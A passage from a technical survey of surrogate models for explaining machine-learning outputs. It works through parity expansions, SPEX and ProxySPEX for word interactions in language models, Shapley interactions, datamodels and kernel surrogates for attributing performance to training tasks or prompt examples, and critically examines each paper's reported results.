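A linear surrogate is also easier to read, because each feature has one weight with one sign. In a spline model, a feature may raise the output over one range and lower it over another, and its effect may depend on other features. Shrestha and colleagues consider MARS about as interpretable as linear regression, but they did not test this with users.

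Tsang and colleagues asked 60 online workers to compare explanations of sentiment predictions. For 26 of 40 sentences, most workers preferred an explanation that included an interaction to a purely linear one. However, each explanation showed only one interaction, and the test used short sentences that the model had classified correctly. The result suggests that readers can make good use of a single word group, but it doesn't show that they could follow a surrogate with many spline terms.

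## Listing interactions explicitly in language models: SPEX and ProxySPEX

A surrogate can also be a short list of named terms, each giving the effect of one feature or one group of features. The list shows which features interact, which a kernel surrogate does not show directly. MAHE adds named interactions to a linear surrogate, but it works best with fewer than 100 features. Two recent methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, extend the idea to texts with hundreds of words.

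*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) illustrates the need for interaction terms with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, since removing "never" turns the praise into a complaint. SPEX lists "never fails" as a pair.

### The parity expansion

Give each on/off feature a sign, so that $a = +1$ when feature A is on and $a = -1$ when it is off. A parity term is a product of such signs. For example, $ab$ is +1 when A and B match and −1 when they differ. Every function of $n$ on/off features can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parity terms, with one term for each of the $2^n$ groups of features:

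$$f = \sum_{S} F(S) \prod_{i \in S} a_i$$

The coefficient $F(S)$ is the average, over all $2^n$ on/off combinations, of the output times the parity term. This is the parity expansion, also known as the Fourier expansion. (Kang and colleagues use −1 for "on", which reverses the sign of the coefficients for odd-sized groups.)

To expand AND, replace A with $(1+a)/2$ and B with $(1+b)/2$ and multiply out. The table gives the coefficients for three small models.

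| Model | Constant | $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | R-squared of a linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| OR | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.67 |
| XOR | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under balanced sampling, every parity term except the constant has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. The best linear surrogate therefore keeps the constant and the single-feature terms and drops the rest. Its R-squared is the sum of the squared single-feature coefficients divided by the sum of all squared coefficients except the constant's. In the earlier sentiment model, where "not" reverses the effect of "good", the expansion is $-0.5n - 0.5gn$, with $g$ for "good" and $n$ for "not". A linear surrogate keeps $-0.5n$ but drops $-0.5gn$, the only term that contains "good".

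The expansion also provides a way to select features. A feature's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the terms that contain it. In XOR, A and B each have an influence of 0.25, and a feature that the model ignores has none.

### How SPEX finds the large terms

A text of 100 words has about $10^{30}$ parity terms, so no method can estimate them all. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and chooses its masks (the combinations of words to keep or hide) to make those few easy to identify. It works in three steps:

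1. Sort the terms into sums. SPEX draws eight random masks, combines them by XOR in all 256 possible ways, and runs the model on each combination. A transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums of coefficients. Each parity term contributes to exactly one sum, so if large terms are rare, many sums contain only one.
2. Identify the large term in each sum. SPEX runs the 256 masks again with a fixed set of features flipped in all of them. This reverses the sign of every term that contains an odd number of the flipped features. The pattern of reversals over many such rounds reveals which features the large term contains.
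3. Subtract and repeat. SPEX does all this with three independent sets of masks. When it identifies a term in one set, it subtracts the term from the other two as well, which may leave another large term alone in its sum.

Suppose the model is the XOR of the second and third of four features, and one sum contains only the model's pair term, with a value of −0.5. Flipping the first or fourth feature leaves the sum at −0.5, while flipping the second or third changes it to +0.5, so the term must be the product of the second and third features. This search never uses main effects, so a pure interaction is no harder to find than any other.

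SPEX chooses which features to flip in each round using a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. For 200 features, it needs 40 extra rounds to identify terms of up to about five features, whereas flipping one feature at a time would take 200. Including the unflipped round, the total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,900 features take 43,008 calls.

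### SPEX compared with LIME and Kernel SHAP

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions about Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) and about single paragraphs (DROP). The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two tasks, and a placeholder token replaced each masked feature. For the question-answering tasks, the output measured how likely the model was to generate its original answer.

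The table gives the average R-squared on 10,000 random masks per input. "Pairs" is a regression that includes every pair of features.

| Task and number of features | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | −1.17 | – | 0.87 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | −6.77 | – | 0.76 |
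| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | −0.31 | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | −0.23 | – | 0.55 |

SPEX beat LIME at every length, but its lead on the reviews shrank from 0.26 at 32–63 words to 0.12 above 1,000 words. On reviews of up to 63 words and HotpotQA texts of 16–63 sentences, a regression on all pairs did almost as well as SPEX, so most of the gain over LIME there came from pairs. On HotpotQA texts of 8–15 sentences, SPEX did much better than the pair regression, so larger groups also mattered. With 64 or more features, Kang and colleagues could not run the methods that list every interaction, which left only SPEX and the linear methods.

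The perfect score on the shortest reviews is less impressive because SPEX's budget there is at least 16,128 calls, while an 11-word text has only 2,048 possible masks.

Kernel SHAP can score negatively on this test even if its Shapley values are correct, because they divide up the difference in output between the full input and the empty one, while the test measures predictions for texts with about half the words hidden. LIME's proximity weights also put it at a disadvantage on such texts. But an unweighted linear regression scored almost the same as LIME in most groups, so the main limitation was the linear form.

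Kang and colleagues also used each surrogate to choose the features whose removal should change the output most, then removed them from the real input. On inputs with 32–63 features, SPEX did best on HotpotQA and DROP and was competitive with the pair methods on the reviews. On longer inputs, it beat all the linear methods. Like other deletion scores, this one measures how much the output changes, not whether the chosen features include every one the model used.

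In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's top ten interactions overlapped with these sentences more than those of other interaction methods. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations list the sentences but not how they combine. A term containing a single marked sentence also gets full credit.

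A more direct check used a reworded trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered it correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX attributed part of the error to the last sentence, a harmless remark about not having stretched, and found an interaction among the words "you haven't yet". Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

### How ProxySPEX reads terms from boosted trees

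Tens of thousands of calls per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by fitting gradient boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It runs the language model on random masks, fits the trees to the model's outputs, and calculates the trees' parity expansion exactly. It then keeps the largest terms and can refit their coefficients by regression.

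The calculation starts at the leaves of each tree. At a split on feature A, it averages the expansions of the two branches, then adds $a$ times half their difference (the "on" branch minus the "off" branch). For example, a tree for AND can split on A, then split the "on" branch on B. The split on B has leaves 0 and 1, so its expansion is $0.5 + 0.5b$. The "off" branch of A is 0. The average of A's two branches is therefore $0.25 + 0.25b$, and $a$ times half their difference is $0.25a + 0.25ab$. Their sum matches the AND row of the table above. The expansion of the whole surrogate is the sum of the expansions of its trees.

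Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and a plain Lasso on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256–512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64–128 sentences, and captioned images with 60–85 patches and words. (For the question-answering tasks, the paper lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models in its main text but a 3-billion-parameter one in its appendix.) They used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 model calls for 100 sentences.

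ProxySPEX had roughly 15% to 25% higher fidelity than the Lasso on average, and the difference grew with the number of masks. It matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the model calls, but ran only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the image model, because fitting the trees also takes time. In the removal test, removing the features it chose changed the output over 20% more than removing the Lasso's. Given the same masks, SPEX beat the Lasso only on the reviews, so a linear surrogate can select better features than SPEX when model calls are few.

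The same method can select parts of a model. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as on/off features and measured the model's accuracy on history questions for 5,000 random subsets of the heads. At every pruning level tested, keeping the heads selected by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on new questions than keeping those selected by the Lasso.

ProxySPEX is more efficient than SPEX because it also assumes that large interactions are hierarchical. If three words have a large joint term, some of the pairs and single words among them should have large terms too. Its trees depend on this hierarchy because they choose each split for its immediate benefit, so, like forward search, they can miss a balanced XOR. They did poorly when Butler and colleagues ran a simulation with ten five-way terms and no smaller ones. SPEX is therefore better suited to such pure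 interactions.

Butler and colleagues measured hierarchy among the largest terms that SPEX had found in reviews and captioned images. For each term, they calculated the share of its subsets with one feature fewer that were also among the largest terms. The average was above 80%, but it is inflated because single-feature terms automatically score 100% if the constant is among the largest terms. In the paper's example, a list of the constant, two single features and one pair scores 88%, even though only one of the pair's two features is on the list.

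### Shapley interactions as a regression with pair terms

Shapley values can be extended to pairs. The Shapley interaction of A and B is the output with both, minus the output with only A, minus the output with only B, plus the output with neither, averaged over the possible sets of other features present. Adjusting the single-feature values so that everything still adds up to the total change in output gives the following results for the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0):

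| Model | Ordinary Shapley values | Adjusted values for A and B | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −2 |

The pair term distinguishes AND from OR and reveals the XOR, neither of which ordinary Shapley values can do with this baseline.

In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) calculate these interactions by regression. They first run ordinary Kernel SHAP, then fit pair terms to the remaining error with a different set of weights. They prove that this gives exact values for pairs when it uses every subset of features. For larger groups, they give a formula that held in numerical checks but that they have not proved. They tested the method on DistilBERT with 14-token reviews, which are short enough to compute the exact values from all 16,384 subsets. It was among the most accurate estimators for pairs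 and more accurate than the closest competing method for triples. In one review, the positive prediction came largely from the pair "never" and "forget", although "forget" on its own counted as negative.

The number of terms limits this approach.

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

With 200 features, a regression on single features and pairs has 20,100 coefficients and needs at least that many model calls. Solving such a regression takes roughly $md^2 + d^3$ operations for $m$ calls and $d$ coefficients, according to *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026). With SPEX's 31,488 calls, that is about 1.4 billion operations for 20 features and 21 trillion for 200.

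*PolySHAP* shows that if Kernel SHAP pairs each mask with its opposite, its estimates of single-feature Shapley values are exactly those of a regression with all pair terms, although it never fits one. Pairing improves the estimates without listing any interactions, but the two features of an XOR with this baseline still get zero.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) combines Shapley interactions with the tree surrogate of ProxySPEX to handle longer inputs. The resulting method, ProxySHAP, calculates the trees' interactions directly from the leaves, which is much faster for deep trees than using the parity expansion. Across 54 datasets it had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, and it can handle more than 1,000 features. Some of the explained models were boosted trees, which favours a tree surrogate, but ProxySHAP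 also did better on language and image models.

ProxySHAP gives a pair an interaction of exactly zero if the two features never appear on the same path through any tree, so, like ProxySPEX, it can miss a pure interaction. An optional second step estimates interactions from the trees' errors and could recover such a pair. Thies and colleagues recommend this step mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, it needs far more than $n^{k-1}$ model calls for interactions among $k$ of the $n$ features. For 200 features, that is far more than 200 calls for pairs and 40,000 for triples.

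### A test on formal grammars

Most of these results measure how well a surrogate predicts outputs or estimates Shapley interactions, not whether the interactions match rules the model has learned. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested for this match in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, using what they call a grey-box method. They trained small neural networks to tell valid strings from slightly corrupted ones until the networks made no errors. A network that does this perfectly must have learned the rule, so they knew which symbols should interact.

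In one artificial language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical. This rule resembles XOR, because neither symbol alone determines whether the string is valid. In another, strings consist of nested brackets of two types, and each bracket should interact with its partner. The researchers also tested RoBERTa, a larger language model trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in the sentence's parse.

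The score is the average rank of the correct partner, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The column headings show what replaced the removed symbols.

| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: valid strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | English: zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
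| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shapley-Taylor interaction | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Archipelago scores a group of features by keeping only that group, and Integrated Hessians uses the network's second derivatives. The choice of replacement for removed features mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Shapley interactions ranked the correct bracket only slightly better than chance when the replacements were zeros, but perfectly when they were the other bracket type. Archipelago found the identical symbols every time when the replacements came from corrupted strings, but did worse than chance when they came from valid strings.

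The results on the artificial languages did not hold for English, where zeros were among the best replacements. The lower scores on English are also harder to interpret, because RoBERTa may rely on relations between words that a parse does not include.

This matters for SPEX and ProxySPEX because both replace hidden words with a fixed placeholder. The interactions they list could change with a different replacement, and neither paper tests them on a trained model with known rules. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) follows the grammar experiments with a setup for training and interpreting language models on artificial, language-like data, which would suit such a test.

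### Evidence for the sparsity assumption

SPEX and ProxySPEX both assume that a few large terms account for most of the output. For reviews of 256–511 words, SPEX reached an R-squared of 0.76 with about 100 terms on average. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 terms were enough to match the fidelity of the full tree surrogate on reviews and captioned images. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that a few interactions were large and most were close to zero across several language models and datasets.

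SPEX identifies terms from only 768 sums, so it would return a fairly short list for any model. A short list is therefore not in itself evidence of sparsity. Fidelity is a better test, and it falls as texts get longer. On DROP paragraphs of 256–511 words, SPEX's fidelity was only 0.48, so its list left about half of the variation unexplained. The unexplained variation could come from many small interactions or from larger ones that SPEX failed to identify.

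Many small terms can also add up to a large share of the output's variance. If a hundred terms are equally large and a million others are each 1% of that size, the two groups contribute the same variance, and 20 features are enough to produce that many terms. A plot of the sorted interaction sizes would show a few large values and a long tail near zero, even though the tail accounted for half of the variance.

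If there are many small interactions, SPEX can miss the large ones too, because the small ones add noise to every sum. If their total variance is $V$, the noise in each of the 256 sums has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{V}/16$. With $V = 1$, a term with a coefficient of 0.06 is no larger than the noise. SPEX's basic decoder can tolerate three wrong signs when it identifies a pair but none for a five-way term, so it loses interactions among more features first. Doubling the number of masks in each set reduces the noise by only 30%.

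Under the same conditions, a linear regression on 31,488 random masks would estimate each single-feature coefficient with an error of about 0.006, so it could keep weak main effects that SPEX misses.

Sparsity also depends on the type of term used. An XOR of ten features is a single parity term plus a constant, but an AND of ten features has 1,024 parity terms of equal size, and any 200 of them would explain less than a fifth of its variance. If the terms are instead products of on/off features, the AND needs only one and the XOR needs 1,023. Kang and colleagues chose parity terms because small errors in the model's outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients, whereas using products can amplify them. They convert the finished list to products when a user wants AND-type interactions, but the conversion cannot recover terms the search missed.

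## Kernel surrogates for the influence of training tasks

The surrogates so far explain how the parts of an input affect a trained model's output. The same kind of regression can explain how training data affects the model. Each on/off feature records whether the training data included a particular example or task, and the output is the trained model's performance on a target. Researchers call this data attribution or task attribution. A related version applies to in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from solved examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The features then record which examples the prompt contains.

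The direct way to measure a task's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. This takes one training run per task and cannot detect an effect that appears only when two tasks are both removed. Another way is to fit a surrogate to the results of training runs on random subsets of the tasks.

### Linear datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, applied this idea to image classifiers. For one test image, a linear datamodel predicts the output of a network trained on any subset of the training images:

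$$g(s) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the subset includes training image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The output is the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They then fitted a Lasso for each test image.

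The datamodels predicted the margins for new random halves with a correlation above 0.99. That correlation pools many test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others, but the linear relation also held for individual images. In a harder test, the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set. The predicted and actual changes in margin had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images.

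Without a penalty on the weights, a fit to 300,000 networks predicted new results less accurately than a fit to 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty.

Subset size also affects which training images get large weights. If the training set contains many near-duplicates of a test image, removing one has little effect while the others remain. As with OR, smaller subsets should give each duplicate a larger weight. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues show a case where datamodels fitted to 10% subsets found near-duplicates that those fitted to 50% subsets missed.

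### Why a linear fit often predicts well

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) explain datamodels with the parity expansion, adjusted for the probability $p$ of including each example. They prove that, for any $p$, the squared error of the best linear fit is still the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms with two or more examples.

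They also developed a way to estimate this error without fitting the datamodel. It compares networks trained on overlapping subsets. If $\rho$ measures the overlap, from 0 for independent subsets to 1 for identical ones, the average product of the two outputs is

$$h(\rho) = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + \dots$$

where $B_r$ is the sum of the squared coefficients for groups of $r$ examples. The contribution of large groups falls quickly as the overlap shrinks. If the output barely changes when part of the training set changes, large groups must therefore matter little. Measuring $h$ at a few values of $\rho$ gives estimates of $B_0$ and $B_1$, and the rest of $h(1)$ is the error of the best linear fit.

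For almost half of 1,000 test examples, the estimated error was less than 10% of the average squared output. This is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because the average squared output includes the constant term. Suppose a margin averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and all the variation comes from interactions. A linear fit would explain none of the variation, but its error would be only 1/26, or about 4%, of the average squared output. The constant may also help explain why Saunshi and colleagues found worse fits for test examples with average margins near zero.

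The choice of output can create or remove interactions. Suppose a network's log-odds of giving the right answer are −2, and each of two training images adds 4 to them. The probability of the right answer is 0.12 with neither image, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both. The four-output check gives −0.64 for the probabilities, which is an OR-like interaction, but exactly 0 for the log-odds. Saunshi and colleagues prove a more extreme version, in which removing a group of examples changes the probability by exponentially more than the sum of the changes from removing each example alone. They suggest that using margins partly explains why datamodels predict the effect of removing groups so well.

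### How interactions bias the linear weights

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, derive a formula for the linear weights when tasks interact. Let $F(s)$ be the performance on the target after training on the tasks in $s$, and let tasks also take fractional weights so that $F$ has derivatives. Write $g_k$ for its slope with respect to task $k$ when all tasks have full weight. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, so $H_{kj}$ measures how much the weight of task $j$ changes the effect of task $k$. If each task is included independently with probability $p$, the linear weight is approximately

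$$\beta_k \approx g_k - (1-p)\sum_j H_{kj} + \frac{1-2p}{2}H_{kk}$$

The approximation ignores third and higher derivatives. Collecting the terms in $H_{kk}$ gives a form that is easier to interpret:

$$\beta_k \approx \Big(g_k - \tfrac12 H_{kk}\Big) - (1-p)\sum_{j\neq k} H_{kj}$$

To the same order, the bracketed term is the drop in performance when task $k$ alone is removed from the full set. The second part subtracts task $k$'s interactions with the other tasks, each multiplied by the probability that the other task is absent. For the AND of two tasks, $g_k = 1$ and $H_{12} = 1$, so the weight is $p$, as in the earlier calculation.

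Many small interactions can add up to a large bias. Suppose that removing a task from a set of 50 lowers performance by 0.05, and that the task has an interaction of 0.01 with each of the other 49. At $p = 0.9$ its linear weight is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.001, so the task would look useless. At $p = 0.5$ the weight is −0.195, so it would look harmful.

The formula also shows that linear surrogates and influence functions give similar scores when the second derivatives are small. Influence functions are an older method that estimates $g_k$ from the trained model's derivatives without retraining.

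### Kernel ridge regression on subsets

To model interactions, Zhang, Duan and Zhang replace the linear surrogate with kernel ridge regression. They measure the similarity of two subsets with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which is another name for the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(s,s') = \exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\|s-s'\|^2\big)$$

For on/off features, the squared distance is the number of tasks that appear in only one of the two subsets. With known results for $m$ subsets, the surrogate is

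$$g(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i\,k(s^{(i)},s), \qquad \theta = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

Here $G$ is the Gram matrix of the $m$ subsets, $I$ is the identity matrix, $y$ is the list of results and $\lambda$ is the penalty. Because this is a joint kernel, it can represent any interaction. Zhang, Duan and Zhang prove that some surrogate of this form matches $F$ on every subset. But finding that surrogate may require the results for all the subsets, and 50 tasks have about $10^{15}$ of them.

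With few results, the penalty determines which interactions the surrogate can learn. As in the XOR example, the kernel is a product of one factor per task, so it expands into parity terms. Each extra task in a term multiplies the term's weight in the kernel by $\tanh(\gamma/2)$. With 50 tasks and the paper's default of $\gamma = 1/K$ for $K$ tasks, a pair term gets 1% of the weight of a single-task term, and a triple gets 0.01%. The penalty shrinks terms with small weights most, so even a strong interaction between two tasks would need many results to show up in the predictions.

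*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* also uses kernel surrogates for data attribution, although Zhang, Duan and Zhang write that they know of no earlier work that does. That paper's neural tangent kernel compares individual data points through the network's gradients, whereas their RBF kernel compares subsets.

### Estimating results without retraining

Training a large model on hundreds of subsets would be too expensive, so the method estimates most of the results. It relies on a first-order approximation of the output around the pretrained weights $W_0$:

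$$f_W(x) \approx f_{W_0}(x) + \nabla f_{W_0}(x)\cdot(W-W_0)$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the pretrained model's output and gradient once for every example.
2. Compress each gradient with a random projection, which approximately preserves the distances between gradients.
3. For each subset, find the change in weights that best fits its training data under the approximation. This is a small logistic regression.
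4. Use the same approximation to predict performance on the target.

The reported relative error is below 2%. Solving a separate regression for each subset also accounts for interactions between tasks, because the best weight change for two tasks together is not generally the sum of the best changes for each.

The prompt experiments use a different shortcut, from *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Because changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, this method approximates the output around a reference prompt, using the gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings. In tests on language models with up to 34 billion parameters, it made subset selection up to 37.7 times faster. Zhang and colleagues report errors below 1%, but they square the relative error, so 1% corresponds to a typical error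 of about 10% of the output.

This shortcut removes most of the interactions that a kernel surrogate could learn. The approximation is linear in the embeddings, so if each example keeps a fixed place in the prompt, the estimated output is a sum of one contribution per example. Interactions can still arise because swapping in a longer example moves the later ones, and because the surrogate is fitted to the loss, which is a nonlinear function of the model's output.

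### Linear and kernel surrogates compared

Zhang, Duan and Zhang compare the surrogates using the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which applies to any surrogate despite its name. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the actual and predicted results for different subsets, so it depends only on how the results are ranked. If four subsets have actual losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 and predicted losses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the predictions swap the middle two and the LDS is 0.8.

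The experiments cover three settings:

- Modular arithmetic: a small transformer learns $a+b$ or $a^2+ab+b^2$, modulo 97. The "tasks" are 25 groups of training equations, divided by the values of $a$ and $b$.
- Prompt examples: Qwen3-8B, a language model, receives four of 50 candidate examples. It either classifies film reviews (SST-2) or works out whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips.
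- Robot control: an agent learns seven of the ten manipulation tasks in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark.

The table gives the mean LDS and standard deviation over five runs.

| Test | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.12 |
| Modular quadratic | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
| SST-2 | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Coin flips | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.01 |
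| Meta-World | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

The kernel surrogate had the higher mean in all five tests, but the gap was clearly larger than the spread only in the coin-flip test. In the arithmetic and robot tests, the researchers sampled 50 subsets and fitted the surrogates to 40 of them. If the other ten formed the test set, a single LDS would have a standard error of roughly 0.3.

The relative gains average about 25%, which matches the figure in the abstract. The abstract describes this as a higher correlation with leave-one-out results, but the LDS measures how well a surrogate ranks random subsets.

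### Better estimation or real interactions

A kernel surrogate can beat a linear one without using interactions, because it also estimates its coefficients differently. With 50 candidate prompt examples and results for 80 subsets of four, each example appears in only about six subsets. An unpenalised linear regression would estimate about 50 coefficients from these 80 results. Ridge regression usually predicts better with so few results per coefficient.

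The paper's appendix compares kernels, which helps separate the two explanations. The degree-1 kernel counts the tasks that two subsets share, so its surrogate is also linear. Any advantage over the ordinary linear surrogate must therefore come from how it is estimated. The table gives the residual error.

| Test | Linear surrogate | Degree-1 kernel | Degree-2 kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
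| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Prompt examples | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Robot control | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The degree-1 kernel achieves about three quarters of the RBF kernel's improvement on modular arithmetic and half of it on the prompt examples. On CIFAR-10, where the features are 50 random groups of 1,000 images, it achieves less than a fifth, so this test provides the best evidence that modelling interactions helps.

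Results for different values of $\gamma$ also suggest that interactions contributed little to the LDS on prompt examples. When every prompt has four examples, the RBF kernel between two prompts depends only on how many examples they share. At $\gamma = 0.00001$ the kernel is almost exactly a linear function of that number, so the surrogate is effectively linear. Its LDS was still 0.51, compared with 0.54 at the best setting. The 0.54 matches the score for the coin flips, where the ordinary linear surrogate reached 0.43, so most of the gain there seems to come from better estimation.

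The most helpful examples in the coin-flip test support the same conclusion. For a query in which the first person flips the coin and the second does not, a top-scoring example had the same pattern and answer. The answer to each query is a parity, since the coin is still heads up after an even number of flips, but that interaction is between the flips within a query. A matching example could help regardless of which other examples the prompt contains.

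### Loss curvature and the linear surrogate

In another experiment, Zhang, Duan and Zhang tested whether linear surrogates fail when the loss is sharply curved. They trained a two-layer transformer on the modular quadratic task with stochastic gradient descent and with two optimisers that favour flatter solutions, SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) and NSO (noise stability optimisation). They measured curvature by the trace of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the network's weights.

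Under ordinary training, the curvature kept rising and the linear surrogate's LDS eventually fell to 0.01. With SAM and NSO, the curvature stayed lower and the LDS remained fairly steady. The kernel surrogate did well with all three optimisers.

This is consistent with the bias formula but does not test it directly. The formula contains second derivatives of performance with respect to the task weights, while the experiment measured curvature with respect to the network's weights. The optimisers may also have changed the networks in other ways that affect how predictable they are.

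### Reading one task's score from a kernel surrogate

The kernel surrogate's weights apply to subsets of tasks rather than to individual tasks. To score a single task, Zhang, Duan and Zhang therefore sample many subsets, predict the result for each with the surrogate, and average the predictions for the subsets that include the task.

This averaging removes the interactions that the kernel surrogate has learned. The following derivation is an inference from the method as the paper describes it. Suppose the surrogate fits $F$ exactly and each task is included independently with probability $p$. Let $M$ be the average result over all subsets. The linear weight $\beta_k$ is then the main effect of task $k$. Since

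$$M = p\,\mathrm{E}[F \mid k \text{ included}] + (1-p)\,\mathrm{E}[F \mid k \text{ excluded}]$$

the score of task $k$ is

$$\mathrm{E}[F \mid k \text{ included}] = M + (1-p)\,\beta_k$$

$M$ and $p$ are the same for every task, so the kernel scores rank the tasks in the same order as the linear weights. With balanced sampling, both features of an XOR get the average score $M$, just like a task that has no effect.

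The experiments did not sample tasks independently. According to the appendix, every prompt contained four examples and every robot-control subset seven tasks. But the ranking is also the same for subsets of a fixed size. If all subsets of that size are equally likely and $\bar\beta$ is the average linear weight, the score is

$$M + (1-p)\,\frac{K}{K-1}\,(\beta_k - \bar\beta)$$

where $p$ is now the share of the $K$ tasks in each subset. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for random halves of a training set. With enough samples, the difference in average accuracy with and without an example is proportional to its least-squares weight.

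The two rankings can differ if the averaging step uses subsets of a different size from those used to fit the linear surrogate, since main effects depend on how often the other tasks are present. The paper doesn't specify which subsets it averages over. The rankings can also differ if some tasks are included more often than others, because the factor $1-p$ then varies between tasks. Neither surrogate fits exactly, so estimation error can also change the rankings. Modelling interactions could reduce this error by explaining variation that a linear fit would treat as noise.

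Averaging does not require a surrogate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues average the estimated losses of the random prompts that contain each example. *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (Chang and Jia, 2022) compared a similar average with linear datamodels. One method scores each example by the average accuracy of the prompts containing it. The other fits a linear weight for each example at each position in the prompt, then counts each example's positive weights. Across five tasks and two language models, drawing prompts from the top-scoring examples raised average accuracy by 7.7 percentage points with the first method and 6.3 with the second. The similar gains are consistent with the derivation, although counting positive weights is not the same as ranking by their size.

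### What the selection results measure

Zhang, Duan and Zhang used these averaged scores to choose the top four prompt examples and to choose three tasks to train alongside each robot-control task.

| Selection test | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, loss (lower is better) | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Coin flips, loss (lower is better) | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Meta-World, reward (higher is better) | 13.1 ± 4.3 | 18.8 ± 5.6 |

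The kernel surrogate's loss was 20% lower on SST-2 and 60% lower on the coin flips, which gives the reported average of 40%. Its reward on Meta-World was 15% higher than the 16.3 scored by influence functions, the best baseline. All these differences are comparable to the spread between runs.

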